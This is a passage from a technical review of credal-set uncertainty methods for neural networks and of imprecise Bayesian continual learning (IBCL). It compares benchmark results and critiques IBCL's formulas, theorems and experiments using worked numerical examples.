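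Here $t$ is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and the prediction is (0.53, 0.29, 0.19). The plain average of the four networks is (0.55, 0.275, 0.175), so the two hardly differ.

In *probly*, the wrapper uses the same ten networks as the deep ensemble, so any difference between their scores comes from how each method summarizes the predictions. The original CBDL experiments found no clear advantage over averaging in detecting unfamiliar images, but here the wrapper's AUROC is higher than the ensemble's by 0.017 on near images and 0.024 on far images for CIFAR-10, and by 0.017 and 0.008 for ImageNet. These gains are several times the variation between training runs. One plausible reason is that a single outlying network can shift a class's upper or lower limit by the full size of its deviation, but shifts the average of ten networks by only a tenth of that.

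The comparison still changes both the type of prediction and the score. The deep ensemble ranks images by mutual information, while the wrapper ranks them by the gap between the highest and lowest entropy in its set. A separate test in *probly* kept the deep ensemble's networks and changed only the score. Replacing entropy with the probability that the most likely label is wrong lowered the AUROC for CIFAR-100 from 0.901 to 0.799, because the new epistemic score is zero whenever all the networks favor the same label. The choice of score can therefore matter much more than the choice between an averaged and a credal prediction. The benchmark also does not show how well the ensemble's total uncertainty, which requires no credal set, would detect the same images.

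Averaging the networks' predictions is enough for rejecting likely errors. The deep ensemble and the wrapper tie on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet the deep ensemble has the highest score in the benchmark, 0.935, compared with 0.930 for the wrapper and 0.927 for a single ordinary network. The deep ensemble also did best in active learning on CIFAR-10, slightly ahead of both credal methods built from ordinary networks. Most of its advantage over a single network came from better accuracy, since an ensemble trained on randomly chosen images already matched a single network trained on the images that were hardest for it. *probly* recommends deep ensembles to anyone who needs one method for all three tasks.

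Deliberately training the networks to differ has not helped much so far. A 2026 method trains each ensemble member on a different share of the highest-loss examples in every batch, ranging from the top half to the whole batch, and then applies the wrapper. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Löhr and colleagues, its AUROCs were within 0.004 of the ordinary wrapper's.

### Keeping the models that fit nearly as well as the best

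Löhr, Mohr and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, choose the members of the set by how well they explain the training data. Let $L(h)$ be the likelihood of the data under model $h$, and $h^{ML}$ the model with the highest likelihood. The method keeps every model with

$$\frac{L(h)}{L(h^{ML})} \ge \alpha$$

and predicts with all of them. The user chooses $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and no prior is necessary. For a coin that lands heads six times in ten, the best-fitting probability is 0.6. With $\alpha = 0.9$ the set runs from about 0.53 to 0.67 and misses the value for a fair coin. With $\alpha = 0.8$ it runs from just below 0.50 to 0.70 and includes it.

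The set lacks the extra width that can signal prior-data conflict, as in the earlier proposals to discard priors that predicted badly. But its width depends on evidence and a threshold with a clear meaning rather than on a designer's list of priors.

Nobody can find all the neural networks above the threshold, so the method approximates them with an ensemble. Ordinary training pushes every member toward the best fit, so the method stops training different members at different relative likelihoods, spaced between $\alpha$ and 1. It also makes each member start out certain of a different class by adding 100 to that class's score. The initial credal set then covers nearly every possible prediction and shrinks as the networks learn. In an ordinary ensemble, all members start by giving similar probabilities to every class, so the credal set is small even before training.

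The *probly* benchmark uses $\alpha = 1$, which requires every member to fit as well as the best model, so only the unusual starting points distinguish the method from an ordinary ensemble. On CIFAR-10, the method's scores are within 0.001 of credal ensembling's. On ImageNet, it is slightly better than credal ensembling at detecting unfamiliar images and slightly worse at rejecting errors.

### Credal sets from a single network

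Training ten networks takes a lot of compute, and several methods need only one. Decalibration, from *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, starts with one trained network and shifts its class scores. It finds how far each score can move before the likelihood of the training data falls below $\alpha$ times its best value, and converts these limits into a range of probabilities.

Its results depend heavily on $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, *probly* reports an AUROC of 0.616 for telling CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10, not far above guessing. With $\alpha = 0.95$, Löhr and colleagues report 0.859 on the same task. The low scores in the table therefore reflect the choice of $\alpha$ as much as the method. Even 0.859 is below the 0.872 that *probly* reports for an ordinary network with no credal set.

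Another approach is to train a network to output a lower and an upper probability for each class directly. Credal deep ensembles, presented at NeurIPS 2024, combine several such networks. *probly* tests a related interval network but not the ensembles themselves. The interval network did worse than a single ordinary network at all three tasks on both datasets.

Evidential networks output a distribution over class probabilities in one pass. Credal and interval versions appeared in December 2025, but the benchmark covers only the standard kind. On ImageNet, the best-known version had an AUROC of 0.735 for detecting unfamiliar images that resemble the training images, compared with 0.777 for an ordinary network. *probly* also ranks evidential methods among the worst at detecting unfamiliar images.

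The single-network method that Löhr and colleagues propose looks for similar training examples. A trained network converts each image into a list of numbers, and every training image gets a weight between 0 and 1 according to how close its list is to that of the new image. Adding up the weights for each class gives a local estimate $\hat{p}$, and the sum of all the weights is the total evidence $e$. The credal set contains every distribution $p$ with

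$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat{p} \,\|\, p) \le \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{e}$$

Suppose there are two classes, the local estimate gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, and $\alpha$ is 0.95. With total evidence of 100, the probability of "cat" ranges from about 0.89 to 0.91. With evidence of 1 it ranges from 0.78 to 0.97, and with evidence of 0.1 from 0.42 to almost 1. An image unlike anything in the training data has little evidence, so it gets a wide set even if every possible network would agree about it.

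This fixes the failure on medical images. With networks trained on blood cells, the AUROC was 0.998 for retinal scans and 0.983 for breast ultrasound. With networks trained on CIFAR-10, it was 0.931 for CIFAR-100, the best of the seven credal methods in the paper. But the paper does not compare these methods with detectors that measure distance from the training data without using credal sets, so it does not show how much of the improvement comes from the credal set and how much from looking at nearby examples.

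The extra width can be useful in a simulated hospital triage task, where sending home a patient with sepsis carries a penalty of 20 and one unusual form of sepsis is very rare in the training data. A single network's average penalty in the worst tenth of cases was 10.2. Using local credal sets with the risk-averse decision rule reduced this to 6.7 but raised the average penalty across all cases from 1.63 to 1.97. Using the credal wrapper with the same rule also reduced the worst penalties, but it roughly tripled the overall average because it sent nearly everyone to intensive care. When the training data contained 30 of the unusual cases instead of 6, the single network's average penalty in the worst tenth fell to 7.4, and the two credal methods had nearly equal results.

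However, the local method does not widen its range of probabilities when labels contradict each other. If the training images most similar to a new one include 50 labeled "cat" and 50 labeled "dog", all with full weight, the probability of "cat" ranges only from about 0.48 to 0.52. The two-task example had the same problem.

### Whether the sets contain the true distribution

CBDL's robustness argument depends on the true distribution being in or near the credal set. Researchers can check this directly when many people have labeled the same image, because the shares of their votes approximate the true distribution over labels. *probly* runs this check for three methods on three datasets. The table gives the percentage of test images whose vote shares were inside the credal set, with the average width of the probability range for one class in parentheses.

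| Method | Mouse bone tissue, 3 classes | MRI quality, 2 classes | Synthetic shapes, 6 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credal ensembling | 3% (0.12) | 27% (0.13) | 23% (0.12) |
| Credal wrapper | 3% (0.14) | 23% (0.13) | 30% (0.12) |
| Relative likelihood | 5% (0.16) | 83% (0.67) | 8% (0.09) |

Most of the sets miss the annotators' distribution, and the one high figure comes from ranges so wide that they exclude little. The votes are also noisy, so with about 15 labels per image of bone tissue, even a perfect forecast of the underlying probabilities would often miss the observed shares. But noise doesn't explain all the misses, because the ensemble's mean prediction for the MRI scans was off by an average of 0.17, more than the full width of a typical range.

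These sets came from ordinary networks. The *probly* comparison on CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image, does include the credal BNN, and higher coverage again required larger sets. Disagreement among several networks therefore doesn't guarantee that the right answer lies between their predictions.

### Training on labels that disagree

All the methods so far either receive one label per training image or compare their predictions with annotators' vote shares. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (Wang and Chau, 2026) puts the credal set in the training data, so it is the closest test of disagreement within the data themselves. If 7 of 10 annotators choose "cat", the method requires only that "cat" have a probability of at least 0.7. The remaining 0.3 can go to any class, including "cat".

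One network with two output layers then learns from these sets. The pessimistic layer minimizes its loss under the least favorable distribution in each set, and the optimistic layer minimizes its loss under the most favorable one. These distributions are easy to find, because the least favorable one gives the free 0.3 to the class with the lowest probability in the pessimistic layer's output, and the most favorable one gives it to the class with the highest probability in the optimistic layer's output. The credal prediction consists of all weighted averages of the two outputs, and the epistemic score is the total variation distance between the two outputs.

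If the layers were flexible enough, the pessimistic layer would learn (0.70, 0.15, 0.15) for this image, which has the lowest worst-case loss with three classes, and the optimistic layer would learn (1, 0, 0), which has zero loss. The distance between them is 0.3, the share of annotators who did not choose "cat". If the annotators split evenly between "cat" and "dog", the score would be 0.5. CBDL's epistemic uncertainty would probably be almost zero here, as in the earlier example of annotators who disagree.

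However, the score may contain little new information. An ordinary network trained on the vote shares would give its top label probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5 in these two cases, and subtracting these from one gives the same scores, 0.3 and 0.5. This is the usual measure of aleatoric uncertainty in the distance-based framework, so in this idealized case the method mainly relabels disagreement as epistemic. Doing so is reasonable when the annotators belong to groups with different habits, because knowing the group would remove the uncertainty, but it is wrong when the image is too blurred for anyone to read. The credal label also drops some information, since it is the same whether the three dissenters chose "dog" or "fox".

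The experiments compare the method with six others that learn from the same votes, including a deep ensemble of five networks. The table gives percentages averaged over ten runs. "Teacher" means the labels are another network's softened predictions, and "smoothed" means 5 percent of each label's probability is spread evenly over the other classes.

| Training labels | Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy-rejection area |
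|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human votes, CIFAR-10H | Two output layers | 87.0 | 2.9 | 97.1 |
| Human votes, CIFAR-10H | Deep ensemble | 87.0 | 4.3 | 96.9 |
| Teacher, CIFAR-100 | Two output layers | 77.2 | 10.6 | 90.6 |
| Teacher, CIFAR-100 | Deep ensemble | 72.7 | 29.9 | 86.5 |
| Smoothed, CIFAR-100 | Two output layers | 79.3 | 2.7 | 93.4 |
| Smoothed, CIFAR-100 | Deep ensemble | 80.3 | 9.1 | 93.8 |

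With real human disagreement, the two methods perform almost equally except on calibration, although the new method needs one network instead of five. The large gains come from the teacher's labels, which Wang and Chau deliberately softened. The other methods copy the softened probabilities and become underconfident, while the optimistic layer does not have to match them.

Wang and Chau did not test a credal BNN. Their Bayesian baselines were Monte Carlo dropout and a method based on the Laplace approximation, neither of which uses a set of priors. Whether a credal BNN would learn anything useful from contradictory labels is still unknown.

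They also prove an upper bound on how much worse the averaged prediction can be than the best ordinary predictor that the same architecture could represent. The bound contains the usual terms for model complexity, sample size and imperfect training, plus a penalty

$$L \cdot \mathbb{E}[1 - \alpha(X)]$$

where $\alpha(X)$ is the winning label's share of the votes and $L$ limits how much the loss can differ between classes. Unlike the term for sample size, the penalty does not shrink as the number of images grows. The result assumes that the true probability of the winning label is at least its observed share. With few annotators that will often be false: 7 votes out of 10 can easily come from a true probability of 0.6. Wang and Chau acknowledge that labels built from a finite number of votes may violate the assumption.

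The method also needs several labels for each image. In the MNIST test suggested earlier, where one annotator swaps 4s and 9s, each image has only one label, so every winning share is 1. The credal labels then reduce to ordinary ones and don't capture the conflict.

Labels can also conflict because the correct rule changes over time. *probly* includes a small demonstration with simulated loan applications, in which ten decision trees predict each decision before learning from it. When the rule for approving loans changed abruptly, the trees in one test never fully learned the new rule, and their uncertainty rose substantially. In another test, the new rule was simple, and epistemic uncertainty fell to zero once the trees had learned it. The trees can safely forget the old rule because it no longer applies, but a continual learner has to retain both rules.

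## Imprecise Bayesian continual learning: the procedure and its guarantees

The main example in *IBCL* is a film service whose model first learns to rate science fiction and then documentaries. A lender can forget an old rule for approving loans, but this service must still recommend science fiction after it adds documentaries. Alice likes both genres equally, so she needs a model that is accurate on both. Bob watches only documentaries and would accept a model that is useless for science fiction if it rated documentaries better. An earlier version of *IBCL* also describes a family television, where the right balance depends on who is watching.

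IBCL describes each user by a preference vector $w = (w_1, \dots, w_k)$, whose non-negative weights sum to one and measure how much each task matters. Alice's vector is (0.5, 0.5) and Bob's is (0, 1). IBCL aims to produce a suitable model for any such vector without retraining.

The usual solution is rehearsal, in which the learner stores some examples $d_j$ from every task $j$ and trains a network on the weighted loss $\sum_j w_j\, \ell(d_j)$. This optimizes what the user asked for, at least on the stored examples, but each new preference vector requires another training run, and the service has to keep old data. IBCL instead trains a fixed number of networks for each task and combines them on request. With three priors and ten users, it needs three training runs per task instead of ten, and an eleventh user requires no more training. All tasks must have the same kind of input and the same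 labels, such as "recommend" and "do not recommend".

### Storing distributions from every task

The designer starts with $m$ priors over the weights ($m = 3$ in the experiments). When the data for task 1 arrive, variational inference turns each prior into a posterior. The program stores these $m$ posteriors and can delete the original priors. For task 2, each posterior from task 1 becomes the prior for another round of variational inference. The program stores the new posteriors alongside those from task 1.

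The stored distributions therefore form $m$ chains, and each task adds at most one distribution to each chain. The program updates only the latest distribution in each chain, so training takes $m$ runs per task regardless of how many distributions are stored. The convex hull of all the stored distributions is a finitely generated credal set, which *IBCL* calls the knowledge base.

Before storing a new posterior, the program checks whether it already has a similar one. It uses the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is the root-mean-square distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For two distributions with independent normal weights, this is

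$$W_2(q, q')^2 = \|\mu - \mu'\|^2 + \|\sigma - \sigma'\|^2$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ contain the means and standard deviations of all the weights. If the nearest stored distribution is closer than a threshold $d$, the program does not store the new posterior and uses the nearest one in its place from then on.

*IBCL* gives a different formula, possibly just a misprint, with $\mu^2$ and $\sigma^2$ in place of $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Under that formula, two normal distributions with equal variances and means of −2 and +2 are at distance zero, so the program would discard one of two contradictory posteriors as a duplicate.

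The paper's main setting for $d$, 0.002, is also puzzlingly small. For a network with 32,897 weights and biases, the standard formula gives a distance above 0.002 once each mean shifts by more than about 0.00001. Training on a new task would normally shift the means much further, so the program would almost never discard a posterior. The reported runs did discard posteriors, so the program probably measured distance on another scale, such as an average over the weights.

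Discarding a posterior can also lose information. If the stand-in serves as the prior for the next task, as the pseudocode suggests, the next update starts without the evidence from the discarded posterior. Each task in a long series could then move the posterior by slightly less than $d$ in the same direction without ever changing the store.

### How fast the memory grows

*IBCL* claims that memory use grows sublinearly, meaning more slowly than the number of tasks, because each task adds between 0 and $m$ distributions. But this only limits the total to $m$ times the number of tasks, which is linear growth. With three priors and ten tasks, the store could hold 30 distributions, or about 2 million numbers for the small network above. Discarding half of the new posteriors at every task would halve the growth rate, but growth would still be linear. It would be sublinear only if the share discarded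 approached 100 percent as the number of tasks grew.

The store can stop growing. If the only parameter is a mean and all tasks are the same size, task $i$ moves the posterior mean by about $1/i$ of the distance to the new task's average. If the averages stay within a fixed range, these moves eventually fall below any threshold. In a test with ten tasks built from CIFAR-100 and $d = 0.008$, the store stopped growing after task 6.

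However, once the store stops growing, new tasks no longer get their own distributions, and a user who cares about one of them gets a distribution trained on earlier tasks instead. This is harmless if the tasks are nearly the same, but otherwise the service saves memory at the expense of distinguishing between users who care about different tasks.

### From a preference vector to a model

To serve a user after task $i$, the program mixes the stored distributions. Let $q_k^j$ be the $j$-th of the $m_k$ distributions stored for task $k$. Then

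$$\hat{q}_w = \sum_k \big(\beta_k^1 q_k^1 + \dots + \beta_k^{m_k} q_k^{m_k}\big), \qquad \beta_k^1 + \dots + \beta_k^{m_k} = w_k$$

where no $\beta_k^j$ is negative. The implementation divides each task's weight equally among its distributions. For a user with preferences 0.8 and 0.2 and two stored distributions per task, the mixture weights are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1.

The program then finds the highest density region of $\hat{q}_w$ at a chosen level, such as 99 percent, and samples networks from it. Some of these networks perform badly, as *IBCL* acknowledges. The earlier version suggests sampling about 100 and testing them on validation data. This is sensible, but testing a network on science fiction requires science fiction ratings, so the service would have to keep some old data, and not needing to do so was supposed to be one of IBCL's advantages over rehearsal.

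The geometric argument for mixing also does not hold for every distance. *IBCL* treats the ideal parameter distribution for each task as a point in a space with a distance such as the 2-Wasserstein distance. A distribution is Pareto-optimal if no other distribution is closer to both ideals, and the paper equates the Pareto-optimal distributions with the mixtures of the ideals. This is false for the 2-Wasserstein distance. If the ideals are $\mathcal{N}(-2, 1)$ and $\mathcal{N}(2, 1)$, their equal mixture is about 2.4 away from each, but $\mathcal{N}(0, 1)$ is only 2 away from each.

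Under total variation distance, no distribution is closer to both ideals than a mixture of them, because the mixture's distances to the two ideals add up to the distance between the ideals. However, Alice and Bob care about accuracy on the tasks, which is not the same as closeness between distributions over weights.

### A set of trade-offs

González-García and colleagues describe the usual reading of a credal set, in which its size reflects epistemic uncertainty. According to Chau and colleagues, machine-learning researchers often use credal sets to represent uncertainty about the data distribution or a prediction. IBCL's set has a different purpose. It is wide mainly when training on a later task has moved the posterior, and it would be wide even if the best weights for each genre were known exactly.

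A preference vector selects one precise distribution from this set, so Bob gets a single $\hat{q}_w$ without lower or upper probabilities. The different priors represent some ignorance, but the equal weights average it away, as a hierarchical model would.

The formula for $\hat{q}_w$ would allow an imprecise version, though IBCL does not use one. With preferences of 0.8 and 0.2 and two distributions per task, letting $\beta$ take all its permitted values gives a smaller credal set with up to four corners, each combining 0.8 of one distribution from task 1 with 0.2 of one from task 2. The service could report the range of predictions over these corners, which would show how much the choice of prior matters for this user.

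### Similar tasks and a convex family

IBCL's guarantees depend on two assumptions about the tasks. Each task $i$ has an unknown distribution $p_i$ over inputs and labels. Assumption 1 in *IBCL*, task similarity, requires all these distributions to belong to a convex family $\mathcal{F}$ whose members are at most a distance $r$ from each other. Assumption 2 requires every member of $\mathcal{F}$ to correspond to some parameter value $\theta$.

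Together, they give each user a well-defined target. Because $\mathcal{F}$ is convex, it contains the mixture

$$p_w = w_1 p_1 + \dots + w_k p_k$$

and by Assumption 2 some parameter value $\theta_w^\star$ describes this mixture exactly. For Alice, $p_w$ is the distribution of films and ratings when half come from each genre.

Kessler and colleagues found that a misspecified model can forget even under exact inference, which is the reason for Assumption 1. *IBCL* describes $r$ as a limit on misspecification and also assumes that the tasks have similar amounts of data. However, neither theorem's proof uses $r$, and the paper never specifies how small $r$ must be. Any finite collection of tasks with finite distances between them satisfies the distance requirement if $r$ is large enough.

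Assumption 2 is much more demanding, and *IBCL*'s example of it does not work. In that example, inputs follow a normal distribution $\mathcal{N}(\mu, 1)$ and labels follow fixed class probabilities $\vartheta$, so the parameter is $\theta = (\mu, \vartheta)$. The family $\mathcal{F}$ is the convex hull of such distributions, restricted to those that are close together. But a mixture of two normal distributions with different means is not normal, so no single $\mu$ describes it. Adding the mixture weights and several means to $\theta$ would create a different model.

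Neural networks have a similar difficulty. A single network usually can't reproduce the average of the outputs of two networks of the same size, although a flexible one may come close. Assumption 2 is therefore at best approximately true in practice, and the approximation gets worse as the tasks become more different.

### What the two theorems prove

Theorem 1 states that selecting a distribution from the credal set is equivalent to specifying a preference vector. For two tasks, its proof writes any member of the set as

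$$\hat{q} = \sum_j \beta_1^j q_1^j + \sum_j \beta_2^j q_2^j \;\propto\; \ell_1 \sum_j \beta_1^j q_0^j + \ell_1 \ell_2 \sum_j \beta_2^j q_0^j$$

where $q_0^j$ are the original priors and $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the likelihoods of the two tasks' data. It then adds up the weights for each task and takes the sums as the preference vector.

This shows how to label a mixture with a preference vector, but the equivalence holds only if the store has one distribution per task. With two per task, the weights (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.8, 0, 0.2, 0) have the same label but describe different distributions.

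The proportionality in the proof also omits the denominators of Bayes' rule, which differ among the stored distributions. If task 2 has 50 observations with noise variance 1, the denominator for the chain's second link is smaller than the one for its first link by a factor of at least $10^{19}$. Dividing each weight by its denominator corrects the expression on the right, but the corrected weights no longer match the user's preferences. So the theorem does not show that the mixture with label $w$ is related to the best parameters for $p_w$.

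The proof also uses the product $\ell_1 \ell_2$ as its estimate of task 2's distribution, even though $\ell_1$ comes from the data for task 1. *IBCL* defends this by comparing chained updating with isolated updating, in which every task starts from a fresh prior. An isolated posterior for task 2 contains no information from the task 1 data, which the paper equates with catastrophic forgetting. However, IBCL keeps the posteriors from task 1, so isolated updating would not erase them. The objection would apply to a learner that kept only its latest posterior. Chaining still helps when the tasks are similar and data are scarce, because the posterior for task 2 can then use relevant information from task 1.

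Theorem 2 is the performance guarantee. Let $\Theta_w^\alpha$ be the highest density region of $\hat{q}_w$ at level $1-\alpha$. Then

$$\Pr_{\theta_w^\star \sim \hat{q}_w}\big[\theta_w^\star \in \Theta_w^\alpha\big] \ge 1-\alpha$$

The proof uses only the definition of a highest density region, which has probability at least $1-\alpha$ under $\hat{q}_w$. A parameter drawn from $\hat{q}_w$ therefore falls inside the region with at least that probability.

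The subscript on the probability means that the theorem treats the best parameter as a random draw from $\hat{q}_w$. The theorem assumes, without proving, that $\hat{q}_w$ puts its probability near the best parameter. The same proof would work for any distribution, including a prior that has not been updated on any data.

Every Bayesian interval has its stated probability under the distribution that produced it. For an ordinary posterior, Bayes' rule gives a reason to use that distribution for beliefs about $\theta$, provided that the prior and likelihood are reasonable. Nothing comparable supports $\hat{q}_w$, because its weights come from the user's preferences. If Alice cares equally about both genres, it does not follow that the best compromise for her has a 50 percent chance of being among the best parameters for science fiction and a 50 percent chance of being among those that the chain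 reached after documentaries, since it may be in neither group.

### Two tasks with opposite means

*IBCL* has no example small enough to check by hand. The following calculation, which is not from the paper, applies IBCL with exact updates to the earlier two-task example, using one prior, $\mathcal{N}(0, 1)$, and noise variance 1. Task 1 has 50 observations averaging +2, and task 2 has 50 averaging −2.

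After task 1, the program stores a normal distribution centered on 1.96 with standard deviation 0.14. It uses this as the prior for task 2 and stores the resulting posterior, which is centered on 0 with standard deviation 0.10. No stored distribution is centered near −2, because the prior for task 2 already included the data from task 1.

Suppose a user gives task 1 a weight of 0.75 and task 2 a weight of 0.25. The single mean with the lowest weighted squared error is

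$$0.75 \times 2 + 0.25 \times (-2) = 1.0$$

IBCL's mixture is $\hat{q}_w = 0.75\,\mathcal{N}(1.96,\, 0.14^2) + 0.25\,\mathcal{N}(0,\, 0.10^2)$. Its 95 percent highest density region consists of two intervals, from −0.17 to 0.17 and from 1.67 to 2.25. The best value, 1.0, is between them. The region would include it only if the user set $\alpha$ to about $10^{-11}$.

Theorem 2 still holds here, since a draw from $\hat{q}_w$ lands in one of the two intervals 95 percent of the time. The weighted squared distance from the two task averages is lowest at 1.0, where it is 3.0. It is 3.9 at 1.96 and 4.0 at 0. Testing 100 draws on validation data would identify the best of them, but none would be close to 1.0. Rehearsal would give a value close to 1.0, because it minimizes the weighted loss directly.

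Bob is even worse off because he gives task 2 all the weight. His best value is −2, but his distribution is centered on 0. The error grows when a conflicting task comes late in a long sequence. If nine tasks average +2 and the tenth averages −2, a user who cares only about the tenth gets a distribution centered on 1.60.

Separate updates would fix Bob's problem, since the stored distributions would be centered on 1.96 and −1.96, but the gap would remain because the mixture still has almost no probability near 1.0. If the user averaged the predictions of many draws from this mixture, however, the result would be very close to $0.75\,\mathcal{N}(2, 1) + 0.25\,\mathcal{N}(-2, 1)$, which is $p_w$. Mixing separate posteriors therefore works well for forecasting observations that come from the two tasks in these proportions, but poorly for finding one parameter value that balances the tasks, which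 is the problem Theorem 2 addresses.

Assumption 2 excludes this case. Because the family $\mathcal{F}$ is convex, it must contain the two-humped mixture $p_w$. The model includes only normal distributions, which have one hump, so no $\theta$ describes $p_w$. Assumption 1 alone does not exclude the case, because the two tasks are 4 apart in 2-Wasserstein distance and any $r$ of at least 4 satisfies it. Kessler and colleagues recommend a mixture model for this kind of data, and its parameters could describe $p_w$.

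The gap closes when the tasks are similar. With averages of +0.1 and −0.1, the stored distributions overlap, and the best value for weights of 0.75 and 0.25 is 0.05, well inside the region. But preferences hardly matter in this case. A user who cared only about task 1 could use the common value 0 and add only 0.01 to the squared error, compared with a noise variance of 1.

IBCL's guarantee is therefore most believable when tasks conflict little, which is when users least need to choose a trade-off between them. Strongly conflicting tasks violate its assumptions. A neural network can accommodate differences between tasks that a single mean cannot, so IBCL could still be useful for moderate conflicts, but the theorems don't establish this and it has to be tested by experiment.

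### Multiplying posteriors instead of mixing them

There is another way to combine posteriors without retraining, and it handles the example better. Monzón Maldonado, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Model Merging for Pareto Front Estimation in Multitask Finetuning*, raise each task's separately trained posterior $p_t$ to the power of its weight and multiply the results. When the weights sum to one and all tasks share a prior, the combined distribution is

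$$p_w(\theta) \propto \prod_t p_t(\theta)^{w_t}$$

If each task's loss is its negative log-likelihood, this distribution peaks at the parameter value that minimizes the weighted loss plus the penalty from the prior. A product has high density only where $\theta$ is plausible under every task with substantial weight, whereas a mixture has high density wherever $\theta$ is plausible under any one of them.

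For the two opposite means, separate posteriors centered on 1.96 and −1.96 give a product centered on 0.98 with standard deviation 0.14. Its 95 percent interval, from 0.71 to 1.25, contains the best value. The table compares the three ways of combining posteriors.

| Weights for tasks 1 and 2 | Best single mean | IBCL, centers of the intervals | Mixture of separate posteriors, centers | Product of separate posteriors, center |
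|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 2 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 1 | 1.96 and 0 | 1.96 and −1.96 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 1.96 and 0 | 1.96 and −1.96 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | −2 | 0 | −1.96 | −1.96 |

The product of normal distributions also has a simple formula. The combined mean of each weight is an average of the tasks' means, in which a task counts for more if the user values it more or if its posterior for that weight is narrower. A new preference vector therefore needs no training here either.

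In principle, IBCL's store has enough information to do the same. Dividing a chain's second link by its first leaves only the likelihood for task 2, up to a constant. In the example, this likelihood is centered on −2, and weighting the two likelihoods by 0.75 and 0.25 again gives 0.98. The program would have to keep the original priors, which IBCL allows it to delete, and it could not replace links with stand-ins. The division can also fail with variational approximations, because the quotient is not a proper likelihood if a weight's distribution widens from one link to the next.

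Multiplying the tasks' posteriors is risky for neural networks, because two networks can perform well with very different weights, and a network halfway between them may perform badly on both tasks. IBCL's mixture avoids this risk because every draw is at least close to a network that the program trained. Monzón Maldonado and colleagues warn that simple normal approximations can be poor when the tasks are weighted about equally, since the compromise is then far from every task's own solution. They get better estimates by approximating each task's posterior with a mixture of normal distributions before multiplying.

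A network can also learn the effect of preferences during training. *Pareto Continual Learning* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains one network whose final layer depends on a preference vector. Each training step draws random preferences and minimizes the sum of the losses on stored old examples and new data, weighted by those preferences. A small hypernetwork learns to produce a suitable final layer for each preference, so later changes in preference need no retraining. With the two opposite means, the hypernetwork would only have to learn a straight line from +2 to −2.

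This method needs stored examples. Its preference vector has only two entries, one for all the old data and one for the new, so a user could not ask for documentaries and westerns but no science fiction. Lai and colleagues let the program choose the preference for each input by taking the one whose prediction has the lowest entropy. Their accuracy results therefore do not measure how well the network follows a user's stated preference.

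## The experiments on imprecise Bayesian continual learning

IBCL's theorems do not show that users get good models, so the case for it depends on experiments. Lu and colleagues tested it on four benchmarks, each a series of yes-or-no classification tasks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Example of a task | Training examples per task | Standard deviations of the priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | 15 | Does this face have a given attribute? | 162,770 | 0.2, 0.25, 0.3 |
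| Split CIFAR-100 | 10 | Aquarium fish or bicycle? | 800 | 2, 2.5, 3 |
| TinyImageNet | 10 | Goldfish or cliff? | 1,000 | 2, 2.5, 3 |
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | 5 | Computer graphics or items for sale? | about 930 | 2, 2.5, 3 |

A frozen ResNet-18, an image network trained beforehand, turned each image into 512 numbers. For text, TF-IDF scored each word by how common it was in one document and how rare in the others, and the scores were compressed to 512 numbers. IBCL trained only a small network that took these numbers as input and had one hidden layer of 64 units and a single output. All the experiments ran on a laptop processor.

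The three priors for each benchmark are centered on zero and differ only in width. Lu and colleagues tuned the widths on validation data, so the priors are settings that worked well rather than rival beliefs about the weights.

After each task from the second on, each method had to supply models for ten random preference vectors. A model's score is the average of its accuracies on the tasks so far, weighted by the preference vector. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, a model with accuracies of 90 and 60 percent scores 84. Lu and colleagues used these scores to calculate average accuracy, peak accuracy and backward transfer.

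This is a weak test of whether IBCL follows preferences, because a model that is equally good at every task gets the same score from every user. Random preferences also tend to be fairly balanced when there are many tasks. If all preference vectors are equally likely, the largest of 15 weights averages about 0.22, so users like Bob, who cares about a single genre, would hardly ever appear.

### The baselines and the headline gains

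Three of the four baselines use rehearsal and train a separate model for each preference. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduced the first, GEM, which stores some old examples and adjusts each training step so that it does not increase the loss on them. A-GEM is a variant that needs less computation and only prevents increases in the average loss over the stored examples. The third, variational continual learning with stored data, is the Bayesian baseline and uses only the middle one of IBCL's three priors.

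The fourth, L2P, normally keeps a large trained network fixed and learns short extra inputs, called prompts, that steer it. Lu and colleagues trained one prompt per task and gave each user a weighted sum of the prompts. Nobody had used L2P for preferences before, and they say their attempt generally works poorly. This is not surprising, since two prompts can each work well while their sum works for neither task.

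The abstract of *IBCL* reports gains of up to 45 percent in average accuracy and 43 percent in peak accuracy. Both figures come from the comparison with L2P on 20 Newsgroups, so they mostly reflect how badly the adapted baseline did there. On CelebA, L2P performed nearly as well as IBCL.

An earlier version of *IBCL*, which did not include L2P, reported improvements over variational continual learning with preference weights of up to 23 percent in average accuracy and 15 percent in peak accuracy. These gains were again on 20 Newsgroups, where the gap was largest. Neither version gives any other figures for IBCL's lead over the Bayesian baseline. For the other three benchmarks, the paper plots accuracy curves and reports that IBCL generally produced the best model. Neither version specifies whether the gains are percentage points or relative improvements.

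The evidence on forgetting is more mixed. IBCL's backward transfer is slightly negative after the second task and then stays near zero or above it. Variational continual learning starts with higher backward transfer and later falls to IBCL's level or below. It does so after 2 of the 15 tasks on CelebA and 3 of the 10 on TinyImageNet, but only after the last task on Split CIFAR-100 and 20 Newsgroups, so on those last two benchmarks it forgot less than IBCL for most of the sequence. Lu and colleagues leave IBCL's early forgetting to future work and list the priors, the likelihood and the variational approximation as possible causes.

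### The best of ten samples

IBCL gives each user a region of possible networks, and the accuracy curves depend on how one picks a network from that region. Lu and colleagues drew ten networks per preference from each of IBCL and variational continual learning, and plotted the best, the mean and the range. The earlier version of the paper drew 100 and used the best to estimate the optimal trade-off. GEM, A-GEM and L2P had only one model per preference, so there was nothing to pick from.

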